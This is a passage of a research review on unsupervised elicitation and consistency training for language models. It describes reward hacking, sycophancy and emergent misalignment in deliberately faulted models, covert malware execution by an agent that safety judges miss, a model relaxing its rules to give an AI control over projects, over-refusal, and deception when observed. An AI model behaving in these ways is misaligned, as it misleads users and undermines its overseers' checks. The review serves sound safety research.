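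### Simpler methods and a hidden anchor

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, asked which parts of ICM produce the improvement. Showing the model a few examples with random labels closed 53–93% of the gap between giving it no examples and many correct ones. Feeding the model's predictions back as examples for the next round (*bootstrapping*) and enforcing consistency raised the range to 83–100%, without ever computing U. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from making the task clear to a model that can already do it.

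Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM. They used the published code and the original settings, but the accuracy of its labels on Alpaca rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. Someone without true labels to measure accuracy wouldn't know when to stop the search.

Increasing the training set from 2,000 to about 30,000 examples improved accuracy by around ten percentage points when the labels were correct. The unsupervised methods mostly didn't improve, and some fell to 50–55% accuracy when the model kept relabelling the data as it trained. Fixing the labels in advance prevented this drop, as freezing did for safety critics, but didn't produce the gains seen with correct labels.

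The TruthfulQA result is further complicated because its consistency rule comes from the correct answers. Two responses to a question must get the same label if they are both true or both false, and opposite labels otherwise. For example, one question asks for the largest European city that doesn't host a national government, and TruthfulQA marks the responses London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg all false. The rule then allows only two labellings of the four instead of 16, and if the model correctly labels Rome false, it must label the other three false too. These relations work as anchor data even though no example comes with a label, and a user who didn't know the answers couldn't construct them.

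### Coherence as a short description

In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) offer a theory of why unsupervised methods can improve accuracy. They define the *coherence* of a set of answers as the log probability that a pretrained model would give them in sequence, with each answer conditioned on the earlier ones. The negative of this value is the number of bits needed to describe the answers using the model, so the most coherent answers are the most compressible.

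In their example, a model predicts which sauces someone uses on burgers and on fries. It assigns a 30% probability to mayonnaise on both and splits the other 70% equally among four combinations, one of which is mustard on burgers with ketchup on fries. Mayonnaise on both is the most coherent answer, but mustard is more likely on burgers and ketchup is more likely on fries, at 35% each. If the model's probabilities are right, the most coherent answer is therefore less accurate, getting 30% of the sauces right on average, compared with 35% for answering "mustard" and "ketchup".

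ICM's mutual predictability differs slightly from coherence because it conditions each label on all the others, not only on earlier ones. This allows circular support. Suppose two answers occur together once in a thousand cases and never separately. Their mutual predictability is perfect because each predicts the other with certainty. Their coherence is only about −10 bits because it also includes the low probability of the first answer. Qiu and colleagues note that philosophers have raised a similar worry about beliefs that justify each other.

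Conditioning only on earlier answers does not rule out trivial solutions, such as giving every example the same label. If the model assigns a 1% probability to a list having the same label throughout, that probability stays about the same however long the list is. But if each correct label has a probability of 0.9 given the earlier ones, the probability of the whole correct list shrinks with each example and falls below 1% at 44 examples. The need for a separate consistency rule therefore grows with the size of the dataset.

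To find coherent answers, Qiu and colleagues use Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly picks one question and draws a new answer given the current answers to the others. If the sampler can reach every set of answers, the influence of the starting answers eventually disappears. But this can take a very long time when the sampling strongly favours coherence, because the sampler may stay near one coherent set of answers.

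Their main theorem concerns learning from some labelled examples with a penalty for answers that take many bits to describe. It gives a lower bound on accuracy in the worst cases, and the bound is highest when the model used to measure description length is as close as possible to the process that generates the true answers. They argue that a pretrained model is the best available choice. As they acknowledge, the best lower bound need not mean the best accuracy in practice, and they did not compare coherence with other penalties. The theorem also assumes some labelled examples. They conjecture that coherence alone can achieve the same result given a suitable number of unlabelled questions, and they support this with a heuristic argument.

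One objection is that the most coherent answers might form a conspiracy theory. Qiu and colleagues reply that pretraining makes most such answers improbable, though they leave open whether it narrows the possibilities to one. Their reply is persuasive for errors that contradict most of what people write, but less so for misconceptions that are widespread in the training text.

In a test of a one-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, sampling only from the current predictions sometimes led to collapse. Sampling from an equal mixture of the current and initial predictions made this less common, so the initial predictions acted as a weak anchor. Average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. The peak accuracies of individual runs averaged 45.9%, but finding those peaks requires the true answers.

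### When something is more salient than truth

Most of these benchmarks suit unsupervised methods, because the examples differ most prominently in whether they are true, and the two labels are about equally common. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) removed these advantages in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They tested CCS, bootstrapping and several other methods on Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. They used bootstrapping in place of ICM because it takes less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy.

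In one test, the model had to choose the correct one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, and the prompt included a statement that a professor favoured one of them, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Adding extra punctuation to one solution usually changed accuracy by less than five points, and changing its verb tense usually by less than two. The order of these effects fits the idea that methods follow the most salient feature, but Canavan and colleagues inferred salience from these results rather than measuring it separately.

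Even when the prompt clearly asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct, nearly every method gave labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The exceptions were methods that combined many directions in the activations. The normalisation proposed in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* didn't appreciably help with the professor's opinion either.

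Another dataset mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good judge would be confident about the mathematics and uncertain about the opinions, but the methods were about equally confident on both. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, reports that bootstrapping ended up marking every liberal answer correct.

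### Malicious commands among mostly safe ones

The test closest to a real safety judge used sequences of ten computer commands written by an AI agent. In the malicious sequences, the agent downloaded and ran a harmless stand-in for malware while appearing to work on an ordinary task. The training examples had no labels, and 50%, 99% or 100% of them were safe. Real logs are probably closer to the 99% and 100% cases.

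A training set with only safe examples poses a problem for these methods, because the correct labelling then marks every example as safe. A rule against giving every example the same label would exclude that labelling. The pairing rule that protected ICM on Alpaca can't be used either, since any two command sequences can both be safe.

CCS has an additional difficulty when every training sequence is safe. In a balanced set, half of the texts ending in "Yes" are true, so subtracting their average removes little more than the word "Yes". If every sequence is safe, all the texts that answer "Yes" to "Is this suspicious?" are false, so their average also contains falsehood, and subtracting it should remove the feature the probe needs. On mathematics problems, training only on correct solutions did make CCS significantly worse, but training only on incorrect ones did not. The same reasoning applies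 to both cases, so the explanation is incomplete.

Canavan and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a judge ranks a random safe sequence as safer than a random malicious one. Random guessing scores 0.5. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, only *easy-to-hard generalisation*, which trains a probe on labelled examples of a much simpler task, exceeded 0.75. It reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with the smaller one. CCS could reach 0.75 with the smaller model if the training set was balanced.

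Even with balanced data, the unsupervised methods did poorly, which Canavan and colleagues attribute to salient features such as length. The dataset also contains an accidental clue, because a weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and none in the malicious ones. A judge could therefore get some of its score by recognising that model's commands. Even at 0.87, the judge ranks about one pair in eight in the wrong order.

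### Easy labels as anchors

The probe that reached 0.87 was trained on labelled true and false statements about which of two numbers is larger. Its training used no commands, so the mix of safe and malicious commands couldn't affect the probe.

Easy labels are anchor data, but they give no floor or ceiling, because no rule like the moves in Φ connects a comparison of two numbers to a command sequence. The label affects the verdict on the commands only because the same probe scores both, so the transfer depends on how similarly the model represents truth in the two tasks. The difference between 0.87 and 0.67 suggests that this similarity is greater in the larger model, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

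The labels determine which side of the probe means "true". For the purely unsupervised probes, Canavan and colleagues used the test labels to choose the better side. Even with this help, which a real user couldn't provide, those probes did worse on the skewed command data.

Easy labels also failed on the politicians' statements, where the probe followed political leaning, as most of the other probes did. If a feature tracks truth in statements about numbers but political leaning in statements about policy, it agrees with every easy label, so more number comparisons wouldn't expose it. Easy cases where truth and the competing feature disagree, such as a wrong sum that a professor endorses, would provide more useful labels, but someone has to know what the competing feature is to write them.

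Canavan and colleagues tried combining the two approaches. One version trained a probe on the CCS loss and the easy labels together. Another combined many probes, giving more weight to those that did well on the easy task. These combinations sometimes helped, but not reliably across the tests. Canavan and colleagues also warn that such failures may go unnoticed in use, because a company that uses a judge to find violations people would miss has no labelled examples of those violations to check it against.

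## Consistency training that changes behaviour as well as judgment

Safety critics and language-model judges assess what something else does. When a model answers requests itself, consistency training can also change its own behaviour. Suppose a model's stated rule is to refuse a certain harmful request, but it complies when it receives that request. Training can make the model consistent either by making it refuse or by relaxing the rule.

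### Refusing the request or relaxing the rule

*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets the developer choose whether training changes a model's stated rules, its responses, or both. The model answers two prompts separately. One asks how it handles a kind of request, and the other is a request of that kind. A scoring function then rates how well the stated rule fits the response, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A weight λ sets the mix between *explanation training*, which changes only the rules (λ = 0), and *behaviour training*, which changes only the responses (λ = 1).

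A simplified case shows how much depends on λ. Suppose the stated rule requires refusing a request in 90% of samples, but the model refuses in only 20%. The two agree with probability 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. Agreement is highest when the model always refuses if only the behaviour can change, and when the rule always permits the request if only the rule can change. If each side is a single adjustable probability and training moves both equally, the side that starts closer to 50% changes to match the other. Here the rule starts further from 50%, so the model learns to refuse. If the rule had required refusal in only 70% of samples, the model would have learned to comply and the rule would have changed to permit the request.

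In some tasks, it is obvious whether the model's behaviour or its description of that behaviour should change. Pres and colleagues first trained a model to simulate flips of 100 named coins, each with its own bias, and told it the biases of only 50. They then used explanation training on 40 of the others. If the model's flips are 70 heads and 30 tails, a reported bias of 0.7 scores −0.61 per flip and a report of 0.5 scores −0.69, so training favours the accurate report. A penalty for changing the flips stops the model from changing its behaviour to match a wrong description instead.

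They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect reports and 0 for reports no better than always giving the average bias. On the 40 coins, R² against the true biases rose from −0.40 to 0.60. On ten coins not used in this training, it reached 0.63, compared with 0.69 for a model that had learned the other 90 biases from labels.

Safety rules have no such obvious side. For these, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 756 requests, with the same model acting as a jury of eight. Each juror was told to reason from a different ethical view.

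One request asked for a company policy giving an AI assistant ultimate control over which projects to prioritise. The original model wrote the policy, although the rule it had stated placed limits in this area, and the jury scored the pair 0. After behaviour training, the model refused and scored 1. After explanation training, it wrote the policy and also scored 1, because its rule for requests about human control over AI now banned only instructions for credit card hacking, suicide and physical harm.

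That second score is surprising, because the jurors had instructions to vote "No" if the rule was not relevant to the request. In another example, a model given mixed training refused to judge whether minority applicants would fit in at a university, and produced a rule against graphic violence. The jury again gave a score of 1. A rule that doesn't address the request can thus pass as consistent with either complying or refusing, which leaves more possible solutions than the two the method is meant to choose between.

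The measured results still varied with λ. The original model complied with 15% of the harmful requests in the HarmBench collection. Behaviour training cut this to 0.5% and mixed training to 3.5%, while explanation training had a smaller effect. Behaviour training also raised the model's refusal rate on harmless prompts from 1% to 10%.

To test the rules, a second model predicted whether the first would refuse borderline requests, with and without seeing the first model's stated rule. The score is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that the rule provides, so a rule that raises accuracy from 60% to 90% scores 0.75 and one that lowers accuracy scores below zero. Explanation training raised the score from −0.09 to 0.81, and mixed training raised it to 0.66. Behaviour training lowered it to −0.29, so a model can become safer while its stated rule becomes less useful for predicting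 what it refuses.

Some of the benefit of behaviour training may not come from consistency. In another test, the second model read the stated rule and wrote new requests that the first model should refuse. The first model originally refused 36% of them. It refused 92% after explanation training and 62% after behaviour training. A comparison model refused slightly more than 62%, although its judge had scored responses without seeing any stated rule.

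Pres and colleagues also had to exclude trivial solutions, such as a model that says it refuses everything and then does so. Their models often drifted towards the rule "be safe" for every kind of request, which may be accurate but predicts very little. To counter this, the researchers asked for specific criteria and penalised refusals that the stated rule didn't require. They also kept training the model on ordinary instructions whenever training could change its behaviour. The training requests must include some that the model refuses and some that it accepts. Another model, Qwen3-8B, complied so readily that there were no refusals for its rules to explain.

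These measures exclude blanket refusal and empty rules, but they don't determine whether the model should refuse to write the policy on AI control. The developer decides that by setting λ. Behaviour training is a good choice only if the original rules are good.

### A medical model that answered "Yes" to everything

In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) found that training reached a trivial solution within one pass through the data. Their model, MedGemma-4B, answers questions about chest X-rays. Rephrasing a question, for example from "Is there pleural effusion?" to "Is pleural fluid present?", changed the model's answer for 14.6% of the 158 yes-or-no questions in a test set.

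They first trained the model only to give matching probabilities of "Yes" and "No" to both wordings of each question. After one pass, it answered "Yes" to every question whatever the image showed. Half the correct answers were "Yes", so its accuracy fell from 84% to about 50%. The model could also have satisfied the loss by keeping its original answers and correcting only those that changed between wordings. Most of its answers were already stable, so that solution was close to where it started, but training didn't reach it.

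Sadanandan and Behzadan then added a second, equally weighted loss that penalised wrong answers, and trained on 500 labelled pairs of questions. The resulting model answered "Yes" to 76 test questions and "No" to 82, when the correct answers were 79 of each. Rephrasing now changed only 4.4% of the answers, and accuracy fell to 82.3%, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. On X-rays from a different collection, the share of changed answers fell from 13.6% to 7.8% and accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.4%.

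The labels here are anchor data and cover the same kind of question as the test. They rule out both constant answers, but the method can't be used where nobody knows the correct answers.

### 108 deliberately misaligned models

Not every bad solution is as easy to notice as a constant "Yes". Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, studied models that already had a specific fault. They fine-tuned seven open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to create 108 versions with one of four faults:

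- *Reward hacking*: exploiting the way a task is scored, for example by writing code that passes only the known tests.
- *Emergent misalignment*: harmful behaviour on many topics after training on a narrow one, in this case risky financial advice.
- *Sycophancy*: confirming a user's wrong answer, in this case to a problem about greatest common divisors.
- *Spurious correlation*: relying on an irrelevant clue, such as rating a restaurant review as positive because it mentions ambiance.

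They then applied seven kinds of consistency training. Five of them use the model's own answers as new training examples:

- *Self-confidence* samples three answers and keeps the one to which the model gives the highest average probability.
- *Diverse decoding* generates answers in three different ways and lets a separate ranking model choose.
- *Multi-view consistency* keeps an answer only if it agrees with the model's answer in another format.
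- *Self-refinement* asks the model to improve its own draft.
- *Self-rewarding* attaches the model's own score to each answer.

The other two methods use pairs of prompts, one clean and one with an added cue that tends to trigger the fault. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) teaches the model to answer the cued prompt as it answers the clean one. Activation consistency training (ACT) teaches the model to produce the same internal activations on the cued prompt as on the clean one.

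Africa and Mani report 602 runs, but their results tables add up to 682 because the tables include 80 runs each for ACT and BCT instead of 80 in total. The last three columns below show average changes in percentage points, and the first of these three columns leaves out the 70-billion-parameter models.

| Fault | Average rate before | Runs in which it fell | Five self-labelling methods | ACT | BCT |
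|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76.1% | 111 of 175 | −9.1 | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | 18.0% | 115 of 160 | −1.8 | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Spurious correlation | 40.3% | 86 of 173 | −0.3 | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 77.6% | 43 of 174 | +4.2 | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Results varied widely between runs. Diverse decoding, for example, cut reward hacking by 27.7 points on average, with a standard deviation of 28.6.

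The large reductions from ACT and BCT may partly reflect lost ability. On MMLU, a four-option knowledge test, models trained with these methods averaged 28% and 26%, close to guessing, compared with about 52% for the other methods. These scores should be treated with caution, because a second table in the paper lists several of the base models near 25% as well. But a model that can no longer write working code or follow a complicated task may also be worse at exploiting that task, whereas confirming a wrong answer takes no skill.

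The pattern also changed with model size. At 70 billion parameters, reward hacking rose in all ten runs, by 23 points on average, and emergent misalignment fell in all ten. Each of these conditions had only one random seed.

### Selection among answers, or a change in the training text

The direction may depend on which answers a method selects, and Africa and Mani prove a simple version of this. When a method samples several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, selection increases misalignment if higher-scoring answers are more likely to be misaligned, and sampling more answers increases it further. Selection reduces misalignment if higher-scoring answers are less likely to be misaligned, and has no effect if the score is unrelated to misalignment.

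In most cases they found almost no relationship between an answer's score and whether it was misaligned. They sorted answers into ten groups by score and measured the share of misaligned answers in each. For diverse decoding on reward hacking in one 70-billion-parameter model, the share ranged only from 47% to 56%. Even a method that always chose from the best or worst group would shift the rate by less than nine points, well short of the average rise of 23 points at that size. Sampling more answers didn't reliably help either. In one test on a smaller model, self-rewarding reduced reward hacking most with a single answer per prompt and had no effect with eight.

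A control experiment, *greedy self-training*, removed selection. The model wrote one answer to each prompt, always choosing the most likely next token, and then trained on those answers. Reward hacking fell by 7.1 points on average and emergent misalignment by 0.8. Sycophancy fell by only 0.7 points, whereas four of the five self-labelling methods had raised it by 4 to 8.

Africa and Mani conclude that the main cause is *distribution shift*, where the text a method produces for training differs overall from what the model would normally write. Their evidence is indirect and consists of the flat score curves, the results without selection, and a test in which the source of the labels mattered more than their quality. Replacing half the labels with ones from another small model reduced reward hacking further, while labels from a much stronger model nearly removed the improvement.

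For sycophancy, they suggest that scoring and selection do contribute. This is hard to reconcile with their score curves, which are also flat for sycophancy. Self-refinement, which rewrites a draft instead of choosing among candidates, raised sycophancy most. In matched runs, only multi-view consistency raised it significantly more than greedy self-training did. The control also used a different sampling method from most of the other methods, so selection wasn't the only difference.

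They propose that consistency training weakens brittle faults and strengthens coherent ones. The sycophantic answers followed a fixed template of approval and praise, while the reward hacks varied widely. To measure this, they compared how a small and a large model answered the same prompts, and found that the answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. However, disagreement between two models is only a rough guide to how stable one model's behaviour is.

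### Earlier reports that consistency training reduces sycophancy

In 2025, Irpan and colleagues reported that consistency training helps stop sycophancy, using the same two paired-prompt methods. Both results can be right, because these methods copy behaviour from the clean prompt to the prompt with the cue. Suppose a model gives wrong answers to 10% of clean prompts and to 60% of prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer. Copying the clean behaviour should lower the second figure towards 10%. But if the model is wrong on 90% of clean prompts, the same training should raise that figure.

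Africa and Mani give this kind of explanation. The earlier work started from ordinary models, which usually don't answer clean prompts sycophantically, while Africa and Mani's models were sycophantic before consistency training. Their comparison of base and instruction-tuned models supports this explanation. With the self-labelling methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B but changed by only −0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version, which had already been trained on human feedback.

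The explanation fits ACT and BCT less well. In the paper's example, the clean prompt asks for a greatest common divisor and doesn't include an answer from the user for the model to agree with. The fault could still carry over if the model had learned to praise and confirm regardless of the prompt, or if training had damaged its arithmetic. The reported results don't distinguish these possibilities.

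### Why exact self-training is neutral on average

*Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) shows that training a model on its own answers doesn't inherently make it surer of them. Suppose a model answers "Yes" with probability 0.7. Training on a "Yes" raises the internal score for "Yes" in proportion to 0.3, and training on a "No" lowers it in proportion to 0.7. Since "Yes" comes up 70% of the time, the expected change is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. The same cancellation occurs with any number of possible answers, because their probabilities add up to 1.

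Individual updates still move the model at random. The model changes systematically only if training departs from exact sampling, and ordinary training programs do so in at least two ways.

The first is truncated sampling. A common setting, *top-p* with a limit of 0.95, keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach 95%. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.96, the program never samples "No", so every example raises the probability of "Yes".

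The second is repetition. Suppose the model is 70% sure of "Yes" on each of 100 unrelated questions, samples one answer to each, and trains on those answers until it has memorised them. It now answers "Yes" to about 70 questions and "No" to about 30. The overall share of "Yes" answers hasn't changed, but the model is now completely certain of each answer.

Sumit and colleagues tested both effects by training Qwen3-1.7B for five rounds on its own answers to 3,000 questions. They measured *entropy*, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many continuations and low when it puts nearly all of it on one.

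| Training | Entropy kept per round |
|---|---|
| Two passes, truncated sampling | 79.5% |
| Two passes, exact sampling | 85.6% |
| One pass, truncated sampling | 94.4% |
| One pass, exact sampling | 100.3% |

Fewer training steps do not fully explain the improvement from a single pass, because two passes over half the data take the same number of steps and kept 88.1%. Each row with exact sampling comes from one run, so the final 100.3% is better read as support for the argument than as a precise measurement.

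Under the standard settings, accuracy on a separate test barely changed, from 57.3% to 56.7%, but the model became overconfident. Among the fifth of answers it was most sure of, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0%. In a single run, training only on the more confident half of its answers increased overconfidence more than training on a random half did, so other methods that select by confidence may carry the same risk.

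These experiments measured confidence, not misalignment. If the argument also applies to behaviour, truncation should strengthen whatever a model already does most often. It could remove the remaining lapses from a model that refuses a request 96% of the time, or the remaining refusals from one that complies 96% of the time.

This also means that greedy self-training is not a neutral control. Always taking the most likely token is an extreme form of truncation, so the training text differs from the model's normal output even though nothing selects among answers. This could explain why reward hacking fell from such a high rate. Suppose 76% of a model's answers are hacks, divided equally among ten different tricks, and the other 24% are one honest answer. Each trick then has a probability of 7.6%, so the honest answer is the most likely single answer. A fixed template of praise would not have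 its probability split in this way. This account is a conjecture, and it doesn't explain why greedy self-training left sycophancy almost unchanged. A better control would train the 108 models for one pass on exact samples. If their faults still changed in a consistent direction, neither truncation nor repetition could be the whole explanation.

### The case for self-consistency training

In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should train language models for self-consistency much more widely. Their main reason is that some faults are invisible in a single response. An answer that agrees with the user may look reasonable until the same model gives the opposite answer to a user with the opposite opinion. Ordinary training scores each response separately, so it cannot directly penalise the contradiction. They also argue that checking whether two answers agree is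 easier than writing a correct answer, so existing models can do much of the checking.

In their position paper, Pres and colleagues recognise that a model may score well on consistency without being useful, for instance by becoming so cautious that it never contradicts itself. They therefore propose that developers either combine consistency training with ordinary training that rewards helpful and specific answers, or apply it afterwards with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

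There is good evidence that the first safeguard helps prevent trivial solutions. Labelled answers prevented the collapse of the medical model, and Self-CTRL used ordinary instruction data to discourage blanket refusal. But a reward for helpfulness doesn't settle whether a model should refuse a harmful request or relax its rule. It may even favour relaxing the rule, since complying usually looks more helpful. The added examples have to include the disputed kind of request to settle that question.

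The effect of the second safeguard, a penalty for change, depends on how the model behaves before consistency training. The penalty would help keep a mostly accurate medical model from answering "Yes" to everything, but it would also preserve sycophancy in a model that is already sycophantic. Africa and Mani recommend correcting such faults before consistency training and testing the model again afterwards. This addresses the problem more directly, provided the developer knows which faults to look for.

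The position paper also suggests that accurate self-description and good behaviour reinforce each other. The Self-CTRL results only partly support this. Explanation training somewhat reduced compliance with harmful requests, but behaviour training made the stated rules worse predictors of what the model would do. Even a relaxed rule, if accurate, can help a developer find behaviour that needs correcting.

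A harder objection concerns models that behave well only when observed. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that strong consistency pressure could encourage a model to form a stable picture of itself, including when people are testing it, which could help it pursue an unsafe aim coherently. They reply that a model trained to describe its behaviour accurately might simply report its deception, and that deception becomes harder to sustain as the consistency checks cover more situations. The evidence from the 108 models gives some reason to doubt this reply, because the most uniform fault was the one that usually grew. Africa and Mani expect deceptive scheming to be coherent in the same way, but did not test this.
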